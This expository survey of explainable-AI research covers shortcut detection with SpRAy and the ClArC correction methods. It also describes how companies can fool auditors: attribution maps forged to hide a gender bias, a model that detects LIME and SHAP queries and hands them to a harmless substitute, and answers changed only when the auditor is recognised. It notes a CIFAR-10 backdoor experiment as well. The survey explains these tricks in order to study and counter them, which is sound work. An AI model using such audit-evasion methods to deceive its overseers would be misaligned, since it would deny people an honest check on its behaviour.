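Anders and colleagues conclude that nobody should treat these widely used methods as proof that a decision process is fair. Their example suggests instead comparing a model's outputs for applicants who differ only in gender. Replacing the man in the table with a woman who has the same income and taxes lowers both models' scores by 1.8, from 0.95 to −0.85, and the estimated probability of getting the loan from 72% to 30%. This comparison reveals the manipulated model's bias, which does not appear in its explanation map.

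The test works because gender is independent of the other two features, so the altered applicant is still plausible. Suppose the bank also recorded a form of address, with 1 for "Mr" and −1 for "Ms". It could shift the full weight of 0.9 from gender to the form of address, and changing gender alone would then have no effect. An auditor would have to change both, or compare real men with real women. If the bank lends to everyone with a positive score, that comparison would show that it lends to every man and to no woman.

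Methods that explain a model by querying it have the same weakness. LIME perturbs the input at random, and SHAP replaces features with values taken from reference data, so many of the resulting inputs are unlike any real case. *Fairness of Explanations in Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2026) describes an attack from 2020 in which a biased model detects such queries and passes them to a harmless substitute model, so LIME and SHAP make its reasoning appear fair. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* recommends keeping the queries on the data manifold. This is the same idea as projection, and it also requires knowing where the manifold is.

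In *Post-Hoc Explanations Fail to Achieve their Purpose in Adversarial Contexts*, Bordt, Finck and colleagues (2022) argue that a company doesn't even need to forge an explanation. They distinguish cooperative settings, such as debugging, where everyone wants the most informative explanation, from adversarial ones, such as a disputed loan, where the company would rather have an explanation that nobody can contest. The company chooses the explanation method, its settings, the reference data and the model itself, and each choice changes the explanation. On one medical data set, a linear model and a random forest made the same prediction in 94% of cases, but even then their SHAP explanations could differ markedly. On a German credit data set, there were more than 100 different valid answers to what would have changed the decision for a single applicant.

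No fact about the model makes one of these explanations the correct one, so an examiner can check them only against the model's behaviour, which requires permission to query the model. Bordt and colleagues argue that an examiner with that permission can ignore the explanations and test the decisions for discrimination directly. Their argument is strong for questions about outcomes, such as "does this model treat women worse?" They are more cautious about how much of what is legally relevant an examiner can establish through queries alone.

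Amoroso, Caruso and colleagues (2026) give a milder example, with no intent to deceive, in *Data geometry preserves prediction but reshapes explanation*. Classifiers based on two ways of measuring distance between the same brain recordings performed similarly overall but ranked the important brain regions differently. The classifiers also disagreed about individual patients, so this is weaker evidence than two models that always give the same answers.

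Cryptography can close some of the loopholes, such as using one model for decisions and another for explanations. In *ExpProof* (Yadav, Laufer and colleagues, 2025), the company commits to a fixed model without revealing it. With each decision, the customer receives a LIME explanation and a zero-knowledge proof that the company computed the explanation correctly from the committed model. The proof discloses nothing else about the weights. For small networks, producing a proof took at most about a minute and a half, and checking it took about a tenth of a second.

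It does not prevent the attack by Anders and colleagues, which uses one model for both. The bank could commit to the weights 0.9, 400.1 and −1000 and then prove, truthfully, that the misleading explanation is correct. Yadav and colleagues acknowledge that their system can't stop a company from training a model to produce innocuous explanations. They name cryptographic proofs of the training process as the remedy.

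Behavioural tests can also be manipulated, because the company may recognize the auditor and answer differently. Godinot, Azogagh and colleagues (2026), in *Manipulation-Proof Oblivious Audits against Deceptive Model Providers*, calculated that changing very few answers can be enough. For example, if an auditor compares approval rates for two groups of 200 people and the gap exceeds the permitted limit by one percentage point, the company only has to change two of its 400 answers to bring the gap within the limit.

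Auditors can include some cases whose true answers they already know. By Godinot and colleagues' formula, auditors using 20 such cases would catch the two changed answers less than 10% of the time, even if the company could not tell which cases they were. Gross discrimination is much harder to hide. The bank that lends to every man and no woman would have to falsify 180 of 400 answers to get within a limit of ten points, and auditors would catch it about 95% of the time with five known cases.

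For the subtle cases, they propose hiding the auditor's questions from the company. The company must answer a much larger set of questions, and a cryptographic protocol lets the auditor retrieve some of the answers without revealing which. A company that wants to be sure of passing then has to falsify many more answers, which makes it easier to catch.

Other proposals rely on information that the company does not control. In *Robust ML Auditing using Prior Knowledge* (2025), the auditor compares the company's answers with a labelled data set that has to remain secret. In *Leveraging Imperfect Sources to Detect Fairwashing in Black-Box Auditing* (2023), Garcia Bourrée, Le Merrer and colleagues instead compare the answers given to the auditor with those that ordinary users see. They show that an auditor with only the official interface cannot detect a well-chosen substitute model, however many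 queries it makes. The data on what users see can contain errors. In a test on census data, the auditor had to guess people's gender from their names and was right 94.2% of the time. With 127 cross-checks and a limit of 750 queries, it detected the manipulation 70% of the time. But the auditor has to measure the error rate independently, because a company that supplies the figure can pass off its manipulation as noise.

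## Finding and removing Clever Hans shortcuts in image classifiers

A developer debugging their own network has no reason to forge its attribution maps, but there are too many maps to check by hand. ImageNet has 1,000 classes and more than a million photographs, and a shortcut may affect only a small share of one class. In *Finding and Removing Clever Hans* (2020), Anders, Weber and colleagues sort the maps by computer, so that a person only has to look at the suspicious groups, and then make the network ignore the artifacts they find. The first version, from 2019, was titled *Analyzing ImageNet with Spectral Relevance Analysis: Towards ImageNet un-Hans'ed*.

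### Clustering the maps

The sorting method, SpRAy, comes from *Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn* (Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues, 2019). It first computes an LRP map for every image in a class and links each map to the most similar ones. If the network uses two unrelated strategies for the class, the maps form two groups with few links between them.

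SpRAy detects such groups from the eigenvalues of the graph Laplacian, a matrix built from the links between maps. For four maps that form two separate pairs, the eigenvalues are 0, 0, 2 and 2, with one zero for each group. Adding a link between the pairs that is a tenth as strong as the others changes the eigenvalues to 0, 0.09, 1.91 and 2. The second value is no longer zero, but the large gap after it still indicates two groups.

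In the horse pictures with the copyright notice, SpRAy found four strategies. One relied on the horse and rider, one on hurdles and other riding equipment, and two on the notice, one in upright pictures and one in wide ones. SpRAy also found a shortcut that Lapuschkin and colleagues had missed when they looked through the maps of all 20 classes by hand. Their neural network accepted only square images, so they had padded the borders of the others. In aeroplane pictures the padding was mostly plain blue, and the network had learned to rely on it. Changing the padding method strongly changed the network's output.

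Lapuschkin and colleagues inspected the eigenvalue gaps by eye, which isn't practical for 1,000 classes. Anders and colleagues replaced this step with a score. They cluster each class's maps several times with different settings and use Fisher discriminant analysis to measure how well the clusters separate. The result is high when the cluster centres are far apart compared with the spread inside each cluster. A class's score is the average result over all its clusterings, and the classes with the highest scores are the first to inspect.

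A test that needs less computation would skip the maps and look for outliers among the network's activations. This works for backdoors, which an attacker plants by adding a trigger to some training images and changing their labels. Anders and colleagues compared backdoors with Clever Hans artifacts on CIFAR-10, using a small grey patch for both. For the backdoor, they put the patch on 10% of all images and relabelled these as airplanes, and for the Clever Hans artifact, they put it on 25% of the real airplanes. The outlier test ranked the backdoored images perfectly, with an area under the curve of 1.0, but scored barely above chance (0.5) on the Clever Hans images.

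The difference makes sense because, in a picture of a frog labelled "airplane", the patch is the only evidence for the label, so the network has to process the picture very differently from one of an ordinary airplane. An airplane with a patch still looks like an airplane, so the network could classify it without using the patch.

The evidence that SpRAy does better comes from a separate test on handwritten digits. Anders and colleagues trained ten networks, each with 20% of the examples of a different digit coloured. Six of the ten digits got a high separation score. For five of those six, the network's accuracy fell below 30% when every test digit had the artifact's colour, so it had learned the shortcut. But SpRAy missed the network trained with coloured 8s, whose score was close to zero even though it often mistook other coloured digits for an 8.

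### What turned up in ImageNet

Anders and colleagues then applied the method to the pretrained VGG-16. One cluster of garbage truck pictures shared the same watermark. Carton pictures had two watermarks, one in Chinese characters across the middle and a small one in Latin letters at the bottom right. The small one also appears in many other classes. For "stole", a kind of shawl, many pictures showed the garment on a mannequin, and the network gave high relevance to the mannequin's head. A large cluster of almost identical laptop pictures showed the same computer-drawn lid with different designs printed on it.

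To check the ranking, they inspected the 20 classes with the highest scores, the 20 with the lowest and 63 random ones, and judged whether each contained an artifact. Within the top 20, a higher score was a good sign of an artifact. In the other two groups, the order was almost uninformative. Even the bottom 20 included artifacts, so a low score does not rule them out. The check is small, and the people who designed the score made the judgements, which they describe as subjective.

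A high score doesn't prove that the classifier uses a shortcut, so someone still has to look at each cluster and decide whether it shows one. For "swimming trunks", the two clusters that contributed most to the score contained good pictures of swimming trunks. The shortcut was in the third of 32 clusters, where the pictures showed men's bare upper bodies.

That decision can be hard even for specialists. Tinauer, Sackl and colleagues (2025), in *Skull-stripping induces shortcut learning in MRI-based Alzheimer's disease classification*, used LRP and spectral clustering on networks trained with brain scans from 159 patients and 201 healthy people. Removing the skull from the images, a common preparation step, raised accuracy from 71% to 82%. Accuracy stayed at 78% or above when they reduced the stripped scans to pure black and white, which discards most of the tissue texture. They conclude that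 the networks rely on the brain outline that skull-stripping creates, and call this a Clever Hans effect. But Alzheimer's disease shrinks the brain, so the outline also carries real information about the disease.

### Two ways to remove an artifact

Once someone has confirmed an artifact, the images in its cluster serve as examples with the artifact, and the rest of the class serves as examples without it. Anders and colleagues train a linear classifier to separate the two sets using the network's activations at a chosen layer. The classifier's weight vector, scaled to length 1, is the concept activation vector (CAV), v. Ideally, it points in the direction the activations move when the artifact appears in an image. Their framework, Class Artifact Compensation (ClArC), uses the CAV in two ways.

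Augmentative ClArC (A-ClArC) adds the artifact to random images from all classes and trains the network further. The artifact then no longer distinguishes one class from the others, so relying on it no longer improves the network's predictions. A developer can paste a watermark into the images, but a mannequin's head looks different in every picture, so for that artifact the method shifts the activations along v and retrains only the layers above.

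Projective ClArC (P-ClArC) needs no further training of the network. It inserts one extra step after the chosen layer:

h(x) = (I − vvᵀ)x + vvᵀz

Here x is the activation of the current image, I is the identity matrix and z is the average activation of clean images. The first term removes the component of x along v, and the second replaces it with that of z. With v = (1, 0) and z = (0.5, 2), the point (5, 2) moves to (0.5, 2), and (5, 7) moves to (0.5, 7). The first coordinate, which carries the artifact, takes its clean average value, and the second doesn't change. The projection also deletes any useful information that lies along v.

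A-ClArC worked very well on the coloured digits. When every test digit had the artifact's colour, some of the original networks got only about 10% right, while all the retrained ones stayed close to their usual 99%. The results on ImageNet varied. Some pictures in the class "jigsaw puzzle" are overlaid with a pattern of puzzle-piece outlines. When Anders and colleagues pasted this pattern into every validation image, accuracy collapsed for a network given ordinary extra training, but the A-ClArC network still got about half of the images right. A-ClArC also clearly helped with the Chinese watermark on the cartons. The garbage-truck watermark hardly affected either network, which shows that an artifact can form a distinct cluster without mattering much to the predictions.

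### Skin lesions and faces

In the ISIC 2019 collection of skin photographs, colourful band-aids appear only next to melanocytic nevi, which are benign moles, so a network may learn that a band-aid means the skin is harmless and miss a cancer. Anders and colleagues tested P-ClArC by adding the band-aid direction to the activations of all images at layer 10 of a VGG-16. This lowered the network's average probability for the true class from 0.97 to 0.11 and raised its probability for a benign mole from 0.51 to 0.94. Applying P-ClArC restored the true-class probability to 0.96.

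The recovery is less impressive than it looks, because the test adds the same direction that P-ClArC removes. For any number c, h(x + cv) = h(x), so the projection cancels the addition even if v has nothing to do with band-aids. At the input layer, adding v made both the true class and the benign mole class less likely, so v evidently did not represent band-aids there. P-ClArC still raised the true-class probability from 0.38 to 0.83.

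Anders and colleagues were aware of this and used heatmaps to check what v represents. They cut the network off after the chosen layer, attached the linear classifier that had produced v, and computed LRP maps for its output. At layer 10 the relevance lay precisely on the band-aids, while at layer 4 it was more diffuse and fell partly on the mole. They also compared maps of the network from before and after the correction. At layer 10 the band-aids had lost relevance and the moles had gained it. The maps are good evidence that v is the right direction, but they cover only a few example images and do not measure how many diagnoses would improve.

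The results for faces were mixed. A network trained to classify faces in the Adience collection as male or female had learned to treat shirt collars as a sign of a man. Adding the collar direction at layer 10 raised the average probability of "male" from 0.51 to 0.94, but P-ClArC then lowered it to 0.40, well below the starting value. The direction probably represented more than collars. Anders and colleagues had computed it from pictures of men only, and the heatmaps showed that it also responded to uncovered ears. In pictures of women, it responded to the outline of long hair in one and a pearl necklace in another as if they were collars.

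P-ClArC corrected 8.4% of the men and 3.1% of the women whom the network had misclassified, but it misclassified 0.4% of the men and 0.9% of the women whom the network had classified correctly. Overall accuracy fell because the original network had classified 94% of the faces correctly, so the smaller percentages applied to many more people.

Anders and colleagues say that P-ClArC will not make a network generalize better, because the weights cannot adapt to other features. They consider it useful for estimating more fairly how well the network would perform without the artifact.

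### Better directions and narrower corrections

Both forms of ClArC depend on v, and a linear classifier is a poor way to find it. Suppose an artifact raises the first of two activations, and an unrelated feature raises both equally. The classifier does best by subtracting the second activation from the first, which cancels the unrelated feature, so its weights point along (1, −1). But adding the artifact to an image moves the activations along (1, 0), which is 45 degrees away.

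*Navigating Neural Space* (Pahde, Dreyer and colleagues, 2022), which Anders co-wrote, instead uses a "pattern-based" CAV, which is the average activation with the artifact minus the average without it. In the example, this gives (1, 0) if the unrelated feature is equally common in both groups. Pahde and colleagues inserted artifacts into images and measured how the activations moved. The pattern-based direction matched this movement better than the classifier's direction did at every layer they tested. The classifier's direction was still better at detecting whether an artifact is present, which is what a classifier is trained to do.

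Anders also co-wrote *From Hope to Safety* (Dreyer, Pahde and colleagues, 2023), which introduces a third method, Right Reason ClArC (RR-ClArC). During further training, it adds a penalty of (∇f · v)², where ∇f is the gradient of the network's output with respect to the activations. The penalty is zero when a small step along v leaves the output unchanged. Anders and colleagues warned in 2020 that penalties on attribution maps may not change what a network uses, since the maps can be manipulated. The same concern applies to a penalty on a gradient, so the important test is how well the network performs on images that contain the artifact.

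Dreyer and colleagues ran this test, which also avoids the circularity of adding v to the activations. In one experiment, they took skin photographs from one class and hid a message in the lowest bits of the pixel values, where it is hardly visible. At test time, they put the message in every image. The table gives accuracy in percent on clean images and on images with the message.

| Method | VGG-16, clean | VGG-16, message | ResNet-18, clean | ResNet-18, message | EfficientNet-B0, clean | EfficientNet-B0, message |
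|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No correction | 76.2 | 34.9 | 81.8 | 56.8 | 84.2 | 62.9 |
| P-ClArC | 75.1 | 49.0 | 60.8 | 59.9 | 19.7 | 29.6 |
| A-ClArC | 75.2 | 49.5 | 77.1 | 65.0 | 77.7 | 72.8 |
| RR-ClArC | 74.3 | 57.0 | 78.5 | 71.2 | 78.7 | 75.6 |

RR-ClArC performed best of the three on images with the message but lost two to six points on clean ones. P-ClArC did little harm to VGG-16, the architecture on which Anders and colleagues had developed it, but severely degraded EfficientNet's performance.

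RR-ClArC can also remove a shortcut from a single class. Dreyer and colleagues trained networks to associate a printed timestamp with the tench, a fish. A-ClArC and P-ClArC made VGG-16 ignore timestamps for every class, which lowered its accuracy on classes such as "digital clock", where similar features are legitimate evidence. RR-ClArC removed the association only for the tench and did not lower accuracy on "digital clock".

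In *Reactive Model Correction*, Bareeva, Dreyer and colleagues (2024) apply P-ClArC only when needed, for example when the network predicts an affected class and a detector finds the artifact. They corrected for band-aids, pen marks and light reflections in the skin photographs at once. Ordinary P-ClArC lowered accuracy on clean images from 83.3% to 61.0% for ResNet-18 and from 85.3% to 51.5% for EfficientNet. One reason is that clean pictures with pale skin or white patches also strongly activated the "reflection" direction. When P-ClArC was applied only if both conditions were met, accuracy on clean images was 83.0% for ResNet-18 and 84.4% for EfficientNet.

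Much of this recovery comes from leaving most clean images uncorrected. Bareeva and colleagues acknowledge that on images with an artifact, the projection still deletes whatever else lies along v. The correction was also modest. In VGG-16, it reduced the share of relevance on the artifacts only from 18.3% to 17.2%, while ordinary P-ClArC reduced it to 15.1%. The reduction was small partly because the conditions sometimes fail to trigger.

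### Shortcuts in models trained without labels

Many image classifiers now build on a large model that has learned general features without class labels, and they can inherit its shortcuts. In *The Clever Hans Effect in Unsupervised Learning* (2024), Kauffmann, Dippel and colleagues looked for shortcuts in such models with an extension of LRP that explains why a model represents two images as similar. They present their work as the first to show that Clever Hans effects are widespread in unsupervised learning, although *The Clever Hans Effect in Anomaly Detection* (2020) had already found them in every anomaly detector it examined.

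In one case, they trained a COVID-19 classifier on features from PubMedCLIP, a model adapted to medical images. The classifier reached 88.6% accuracy on chest X-rays from two sources, but on the more varied source it wrongly classified 40% of the X-rays from patients without COVID-19 as positive. The maps showed that PubMedCLIP represented X-rays of COVID-19 patients as similar partly because of the lettering printed on the images.

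CLIP, a general model trained on images and their captions, also used a shortcut for garbage trucks. It rated two pictures of them as similar because of a logo in the corner. When Kauffmann and colleagues put a logo on every test image, the accuracy of a truck classifier built on CLIP fell from 85.0% to 80.5%. A standard network trained with labels lost only 0.6 points, which fits the earlier finding that the watermark hardly affected VGG-16. CLIP benefits more from learning to recognize lettering, because text in an image often helps match the image to its caption.

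They repaired CLIP itself by removing the features in an early layer that responded most strongly to text. Accuracy with the logo rose to 85.0%, and accuracy on the original images did not fall. The repair carries over to every classifier later built on the model, so nobody has to correct each one separately. However, it would probably worsen classifiers that need to read text, for example on road signs.
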